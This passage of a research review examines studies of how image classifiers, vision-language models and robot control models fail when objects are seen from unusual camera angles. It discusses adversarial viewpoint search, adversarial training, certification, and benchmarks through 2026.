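Searching for bad views added another 25 points for ResNet-50 and 15 for ViT-B/16. Replacing ViewFool with GMVFool inside the loop added only about one point more. The replacement helped more when the test views came from ViewFool, raising ResNet-50's accuracy from 55.12% to 59.84% and ViT-B/16's from 79.53% to 82.81%. Ruan and colleagues took this to mean that training on more varied views generalises better to other attacks. The gains are consistent in direction, but their size is uncertain because the test used 100 objects and the paper reports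 no repeat runs.

They also did not say whether they searched again for bad views after retraining each classifier. If they reused views found against the original classifier, a new search might lower the VIAT scores.

The gain on unseen objects is the main advance over Alcorn and colleagues, whose retrained AlexNet still misclassified 89.2% of random poses of new objects. But VIAT used 900 training objects and Alcorn's team used 30, so the number of objects may matter as much as the method.

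### Real photographs

ResNet-50 improved much less on other datasets, where Ruan and colleagues tested it on the classes it had trained on:

| Dataset | Photographs only | Plus random views | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |
| MIRO | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |
| CO3D | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| OOWL | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% |
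| ImageNet-R | 45.06% | 45.09% | 46.51% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.03% | 18.65% | 20.32% |

ImageNet-V, the benchmark made with ViewFool, consists of rendered images much like those VIAT trains on. The other six datasets do not. The accuracy gain was below 1.5 points on five of them and 8.45 points on MIRO, which shows 120 objects from viewpoints all around a sphere. Ruan and colleagues noted that CO3D and OOWL lack such full coverage, so VIAT may help mainly with angles that those datasets seldom contain.

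ObjectNet's photographs include unusual angles, but the gain there was only 1.47 points. ResNet-50 gained about as much on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects, and on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Neither dataset mainly tests viewpoint, so the improvement on ObjectNet may reflect a slightly better classifier in general.

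Gains on the Objectron videos were similarly modest, averaging 2.3 points. Accuracy rose from 76.28% to 76.73% for shoes, 81.42% to 86.93% for cameras, 97.67% to 99.07% for mugs, 38.82% to 39.75% for chairs and 60.19% to 63.40% for computers. Mugs had little room for improvement, but chairs gained less than one point despite their low starting accuracy.

### ImageNet-V+ and its overlap with the training data

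The highest scores for VIAT come from ImageNet-V+, a benchmark ten times the size of ImageNet-V. Ruan and colleagues made it by running GMVFool against ViT-B/16 on the 1,000 IM3D objects and keeping 100 rendered images of each. They tested 40 ordinary classifiers, of which MAE ViT-H was again the best, with 29.37%. They also trained eight classifiers with VIAT:

| Classifier | Standard training | VIAT |
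|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 24.00% | 79.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.80% | 75.49% |
| DeiT-B | 17.46% | 61.09% |
| Inception-v3 | 11.33% | 35.68% |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.90% | 34.53% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 14.27% | 33.79% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.74% | 31.28% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 12.61% | 26.89% |

The first three are transformers and the rest are convolutional networks.

These numbers are poor evidence of how VIAT handles new objects, because 900 of the benchmark's 1,000 objects were in its training split. Ruan and colleagues gave no separate score for the other 100. A ViT-B/16 that misnamed every image of those 100 objects could still score 75.49% by naming 84% of the remaining images correctly. For ViT-B/16, the training and benchmark views also overlap, since VIAT's initial search also ran GMVFool against a ViT-B/16 on the 900 shared objects. The 83.13% in the main test is better evidence, because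 it comes from objects held out of training.

Another problem with the comparison is that the 40 ordinary classifiers may have had more labels to choose from. Ruan and colleagues described them as pre-trained on ImageNet, which normally means 1,000 labels, but did not say whether they limited them to the 100 labels used to train the classifiers in the main VIAT experiments. If they did not, an ordinary classifier could call an apple a tennis ball, as ResNet-50 did in the ViewFool tests, but a classifier trained with VIAT could not, because IM3D has no tennis balls. The standard ViT-B/16 scored 29.10% in the main test and 11.80% in this one, although both used GMVFool. A longer list of labels would help explain the lower score, but so might the different objects.

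After VIAT, ResNet-50 scored 59.61% on unseen objects in the main test but only 31.28% on ImageNet-V+, even though it had trained on most of the ImageNet-V+ objects and the views were chosen to fool a different network. With standard training, it did better on ImageNet-V+ than in the main test. Ruan and colleagues did not explain the reversal, so it is hard to say how well VIAT works for convolutional networks.

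### ViewRS: a guarantee for small camera shifts

A search that finds no error doesn't prove that there is none, so Ruan and colleagues added ViewRS in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. ViewRS calculates how far the camera can move without changing the classifier's answer. It adapts randomized smoothing, a method already used for pixel changes.

ViewRS starts from an ordinary view of the object and shifts the camera at random many times. The classifier names the object in each rendered image, and the most common answer wins. This vote is in effect a new, smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it and not to the original one. If the winning label has probability $p_A$ above one half, the vote cannot change for any camera shift smaller than

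$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random shifts and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

If the right answer gets 90% of the vote, then in the worst case all the wrong answers lie together on one side, in the outer 10% of the bell curve. That region begins 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. Moving the camera that far towards it puts the centre of the curve on the region's boundary, so half the votes are wrong. After any smaller move, the right answer still has a majority. Ruan and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.1$, which gives a radius of 0.128.

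Nobody can measure $p_A$ exactly, so ViewRS estimates a lower limit from 1,000 samples, with a 0.001 probability that the limit is wrong. The largest radius an object can get with these settings is 0.246, when all 1,000 votes agree and the limit is $0.001^{1/1000}$, or 99.3%.

A radius of 0.1 allows the camera to shift by up to 18° in yaw, 3° in pitch or 7° in roll. The radius limits the combined shift, so the camera cannot move by all three amounts at once.

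VIAT raised ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150, equivalent to 19° and 27° of yaw alone. Its certified accuracy, the share of objects that the smoothed classifier names correctly with a guarantee, rose from 41% to 77%. ViT-B/16 had less room to improve. Its radius rose from 0.167 to 0.201 and its certified accuracy from 78% to 94%.

The average radius probably covers only the objects that ResNet-50 got right. If failures counted as zeros, the 41% of objects it got right before VIAT would need an average radius of 0.105/0.41, or 0.256, which is above the maximum. If the average does cover only successes, the figure after VIAT includes many objects that ResNet-50 got wrong before, and the rise in radius understates the improvement.

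The standard ResNet-50 classified only 41% of the objects correctly, even though the random shifts are fairly small and start from an ordinary view. This is another sign that it had trouble with the synthetic objects themselves, and that VIAT's gains come partly from training on such objects.

The guarantee covers only rendered images. Extending it to physical objects would require a limit on how much the reality gap can affect the classifier, and ViewRS does not provide one. The guarantee also covers only viewpoints near one ordinary view, and 27° of yaw falls far short of the back of an object.

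## Vision-language models and independent tests (2023 to 2026)

Vision-language models learn from a much wider range of pictures than ImageNet classifiers do. OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, trained on two billion captioned web images, which must include many more odd angles. Such a model turns each picture and sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, the model compares the picture's embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a forklift" and picks the closest, with no extra training on the categories.

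In July 2023, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* reported several of these models' scores on ImageNet-V+, the benchmark of views that GMVFool found by attacking a ViT-B/16. The IM3D column below gives their scores on the same synthetic objects from a range of views chosen without a search.

| Model | ImageNet | IM3D | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 77.40% | 83.76% | 57.92% |
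| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 73.86% | 76.38% | 50.05% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.96% | 76.16% | 48.49% |
| BLIP ViT-B/16 | 70.02% | 70.73% | 40.08% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.94% | 66.60% | 37.99% |
| ALBEF | 66.06% | 52.88% | 26.22% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 65.12% | 53.36% | 2.51% |

CLIP ViT-L/14 dropped 6 points from photographs to IM3D and another 28 from IM3D to ImageNet-V+. Most of the drop therefore came from the selected views rather than the objects' synthetic look.

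The best ordinary classifier scored 29.37% on ImageNet-V+, so training on web data seems to have reduced the weakness without removing it. The comparison may overstate the vision-language models' advantage, because the ordinary classifiers may have had more labels to choose from and the views came from a search against ViT-B/16. A search aimed at CLIP or BLIP-2 would probably have found views that were harder for them. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 2.51%, which is hard to explain, since an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 15.74%.

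### Omniview-Tuning: captions for many views of one object

VIAT requires a lot of computation for models of this size. *Omniview-Tuning*, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024, reports that training a ResNet-50 with VIAT on 1,000 objects took around 400 GPU-hours. Their new method uses MVCap, a fixed collection of 4.6 million captioned images of about 95,000 objects, and does not need a NeRF.

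About 24,500 of the objects are 3D models from Objaverse and IM3D, each of which Ruan and colleagues rendered from 100 random viewpoints. The others are real objects from MVImgNet, a collection of videos filmed around everyday things. The vision-language model InstructBLIP wrote the captions, but it had the same weakness the captions were meant to fix, calling a couch a bed or a chair from some angles. The researchers solved this by including the correct category in the prompt.

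The training objective has two parts:

$$\min_{\mathbf{W}}\ \Bigl[L_{\text{match}} + \lambda \sum_i\ \max_{|O_i|=K}\ \sum_{j \in O_i} \max\bigl(d(z_{ij}, c_i) + m,\ 0\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$L_{\text{match}}$ is the usual loss for matching pictures to captions. In the second part, $z_{ij}$ is the embedding of view $j$ of object $i$, $c_i$ is the centre of that object's embeddings, $d$ is the distance between them and $m$ is a fixed margin. $O_i$ is the set of the $K$ views farthest from the centre, with $K = 5$ in the main experiments. If a forklift has 100 views, training pulls the embeddings of the five farthest views towards the centre. Views with close neighbours get more weight in the calculation of the centre, so a few outliers have little effect on it.

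This is a less compute-intensive form of VIAT's minimax, because ranking existing pictures is much easier than searching over camera positions. One pass through MVCap took about 12 GPU-hours for the smaller models.

Ruan and colleagues also changed only a small part of each model, to preserve its existing abilities. They froze the text encoder and the original weights of the image encoder, then added low-rank corrections (LoRA) to the image encoder. These corrections are products of two thin matrices with few adjustable numbers. A small module, VIFormer, transforms the resulting embedding and contributes a tenth of the final result. For the largest models, they trained 11.8 million of 428 million weights.

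The results below are for two versions of CLIP with the same ViT-L/14 design. The OOD-CV photographs used here show objects in unusual poses, and CIFAR-100 contains small pictures in 100 classes.

| Test | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP, tuned | MetaCLIP | MetaCLIP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 53.2% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet-V | 65.7% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 52.4% | 57.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
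| MIRO | 42.3% | 50.0% | 48.1% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet | 75.2% | 77.3% | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.7% | 79.2% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.5% | 71.3% | 81.8% | 77.0% |

The large gains on ImageNet-V+ are the least reliable, because that benchmark shows objects from IM3D, which is part of MVCap, and Ruan and colleagues did not say that they excluded the test objects from training. On the other three viewpoint tests, OpenCLIP gained 6.4 points on average, while MetaCLIP, which started out stronger, lost half a point.

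Tuning also lowered accuracy on some ordinary tests by more than the paper's emphasis on preserving performance suggests. The smallest OpenCLIP model fell from 61.0% to 50.3% on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic versions of objects, and from 75.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100. The paper's opening figure shows larger gains than the table above, such as 24.0 points on ImageNet-V+. These gains match the difference between the tuned OpenCLIP and OpenAI's original CLIP, which is not the model that Ruan and colleagues tuned.

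Among untuned models with the same ViT-L/14 design, OpenAI's CLIP scored 45.8% on ImageNet-V+, OpenCLIP 53.2%, EVA-CLIP 61.1% and MetaCLIP 66.4%. Better general training thus raised the score by about 20 points, without any special focus on viewpoint.

The search for the worst views mattered less here than in VIAT. When Ruan and colleagues replaced the five most deviant views with five random ones, the smallest OpenCLIP model's average accuracy on the viewpoint tests fell only from 52.6% to 51.5%. Adding the part of the objective that pulls views together had a bigger effect, raising the large OpenCLIP model's average from 57.5% to 62.3%.

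Ruan and colleagues then put a tuned CLIP into LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process images and a language model to generate text. The share of captions with the right category rose from 20.4% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+ with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. On photographs of objects in unusual poses, the share barely changed, from 46.4% to 46.5%.

### AdvDreamer: from a single photograph

ViewFool needs about 100 pictures of an object, which rules out most existing photographs. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Dong co-authored and which appeared at ICCV in 2025, presents a method that needs only one photograph. The program cuts the object out of the photograph and fills the hole in the background. TripoSR, a network that estimates a 3D shape from one view, rebuilds the object. The program then turns, shifts or resizes it, and an image generator puts it back into the scene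 with suitable shadows.

Much of this is guesswork, since one photograph does not show the back of the object. A search for the model's worst errors could easily select pictures where the object is misshapen. Ruan and colleagues therefore trained a second network to score how realistic each picture looks and how physically plausible the scene is. They trained it on 120,000 examples that GPT-4o scored and volunteers checked.

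The search adjusts a Gaussian distribution over six numbers: three rotations, two shifts and a scale. At each step it draws samples, keeps the ten that most weaken the match between the model's image encoding and the correct label, and moves the distribution towards the five most natural-looking of those. It stops after 15 steps. One photograph takes about 17 minutes on an RTX 3090, while ViewFool needed 11 hours per object on the same type of card.

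Ruan and colleagues used 300 photographs from 30 categories for each dataset. The table gives accuracy for naming objects and answering questions about pictures. "Found region" is the average accuracy over ten samples from the final distribution, and "centre" is the accuracy on the picture at the distribution's midpoint.

| Model and task | Original | Random changes | Found region | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
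| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14, naming | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, questions | 68.6% | 56.3% | 54.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, questions | 68.6% | 51.7% | 43.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o, questions | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Random changes accounted for 19 of the 25 points GPT-4o lost. Some of those 19 points may come from something other than the angle, because the "original" pictures are untouched photographs and the comparison also includes any loss caused by cutting out and rebuilding the object. The naturalness network raised the average realism score from 1.60 to only 2.52 on a five-point scale.

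For OpenCLIP, the gap between 54.0% and 18.0% is also much wider than the corresponding one in ViewFool. The centre picture usually fools the model, but pictures from the region around it fool it less than half the time. One would expect this if many of the errors depended on details of one generated picture.

In the captioning test, GPT-4 gave each caption a total score out of 30 for accuracy, confidence and coherence. The score for GPT-4o's captions of COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, fell from 25.0 to 16.1 at the centre. Ruan and colleagues described the falls as nearly 50% across the models, but the largest in their table is about 41%. They searched for the bad poses on OpenAI's CLIP because GPT-4o's image encoder is not public, so these results also show that the poses transfer from CLIP to GPT-4o.

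The AdvDreamer paper tested its method on 12 real objects from streets and homes by filming them in the poses the method had found. OpenCLIP named all 12 correctly in their natural state, none in the generated images, and 51.3% correctly across the 3,807 video frames. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 83.3% to 25.0% on the generated images and 33.6% on video. The real poses clearly caused errors, but OpenCLIP's accuracy dropped only about half as much on video as on the generated images.

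The difficult pictures, including some from the physical test, make up a benchmark of 215 examples called MM3DTBench. GPT-4o, CogVLM and InternVL did best of the 13 models tested, most of which scored below 50%. Claude 3 scored 30.0%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Whether people recognise the objects

ViewFool and VIAT rest on the untested assumption that people can recognise objects from the views that fool classifiers. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing it, with 24 Finnish students and 3D models of 51 kinds of object on a plain background.

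They rendered each object upright and in 180 random rotations, then sorted the rotated pictures by whether EfficientNet, a strong ImageNet classifier, named them correctly. The final set had 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated ones that EfficientNet had named correctly and 45 rotated ones that it had named incorrectly. For each picture, students and models chose between the correct label and a wrong one to which EfficientNet had assigned a high probability, so guessing would give 50%.

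| Viewer | Accuracy on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 79.7% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

The five classifiers averaged 99.6% accuracy on upright objects, so rotation caused nearly all of their errors. The choice of pictures put them at a disadvantage, because EfficientNet had already misclassified almost half of the rotated set and networks tend to make the same mistakes. But even on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly, the best classifier was only 82% accurate, while people were nearly perfect.

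People needed time, however, and did only about as well as the classifiers when they saw an image for 40 milliseconds followed by a flickering pattern, although they made different mistakes. All the classifiers labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people saw the overall shape. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that recognising an object from an odd view takes extra processing that a network with a single forward pass cannot do. Gemini's scores show that a machine can reach the human level on this test, though nobody outside Google knows how much its training data contributed.

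The experiment supports the assumption behind ViewFool but does not settle it. It used random poses instead of searching for the worst one, and choosing between "stretcher" and "matchstick" is easier than naming an object unprompted. ViewFool's rendered images also contain smears and other flaws that the experiment's clean pictures lacked.

### Whether rare views are the cause

Dong, Ruan and colleagues blame the errors mainly on the scarcity of unusual angles in the training photographs. There is good evidence for this. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions of images or more were quite robust to unusual poses, and the CLIP results above also support this explanation.

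Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, tested image classifiers on data in which no view is rare. They rendered about half a million pictures of 3D models from 11 categories, sampling the camera's position and direction, the lens and the lighting uniformly from fixed ranges. On new pictures sampled the same way, a ResNet-18 trained only on this dataset was right 75% of the time and a vision transformer 58%. The errors were spread across all camera positions, with no obvious clusters.

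Next, they took pictures that a classifier got right and searched nearby camera settings for an error. They found one in 71% of cases for the ResNet-18, moving the camera by an average of only 1.83% of its range, and in 85% of cases for the vision transformer, with an average change of 1.34%. Networks designed to ignore small shifts of the picture did somewhat better, but searches still succeeded about half the time.

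So covering the views evenly does not make a classifier reliable. But these classifiers were not very accurate, and a model that misclassifies a quarter of all pictures will have errors close to many of the pictures it gets right. The objects had no surface texture and the lights had random colours, which made the task harder than usual. A sample of 1,000 pictures per object is also small when 21 to 54 camera and lighting settings vary at once.

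Madan and colleagues also reported that training on the errors did not help. They added 20,000 of the errors they had found to 100,000 training points, and their search still found errors every time. This would count against VIAT if it also held for images, but the experiment used abstract points with 100 coordinates. VIAT's gains on unseen objects are more direct evidence about images.

ViewFool may have found a different kind of error from the one Madan and colleagues found. ViewFool found broad regions of viewpoints where a classifier almost always fails, and more varied training images should shrink those regions. The errors Madan and colleagues found are scattered among correct answers and are probably much harder to remove through training.

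### Robots and moved cameras

Since 2025, much of the testing of camera position has moved to vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took simulated tasks on which these models score highly and changed one thing at a time. They moved the camera back to as much as twice its usual distance, moved it around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turned it by 2° to 10°, but did not search for the worst position.

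| Model | Success, usual camera | Success, changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| π0-Fast | 85.5% | 66.4% |

The wrist camera helps because it is attached to the arm, so moving the outside camera doesn't affect it. Changing the robot's starting position reduced performance by a similar amount, while a new background affected most of the models much less.

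A robot can fail when the camera moves even if it recognises every object. It has to turn a position in the picture into an arm movement, and the same position now corresponds to a different place on the table. Results in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) support this interpretation. A model trained only with the usual camera view succeeded 45.7% of the time when the camera turned slightly, but only 1.1% of the time when it moved straight back, which makes objects look smaller without showing a new side of them.

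Training on varied views works well for robots, at least in simulation. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions, and its success rate with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training runs came from the same software as the test, so the model had been trained on much the same kinds of change.

*Cross-View Action Consistency*, from August 2026, used an idea close to Omniview-Tuning's. It showed the model two views of the same moment and penalised it for choosing different actions. With changed cameras, the model succeeded 87.2% of the time, compared with 79.8% when trained on the same pairs without the penalty and 16.8% when trained with the usual camera alone. Performance with the usual camera did not drop.

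Other models from late 2026 still had trouble with camera changes, even when they did well overall. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus but 60.9% on camera changes, about 15 points behind the best competitor. *PLaW-VLA* (2026), also from October, reported 72.7% overall and 41.5% on camera changes. In November, *Leap-VLA* (2026) reached 77.2% on camera changes after training only on the original tasks. Its weak points were lighting (53.5%) and background (55.6%), which had given most earlier models little trouble.
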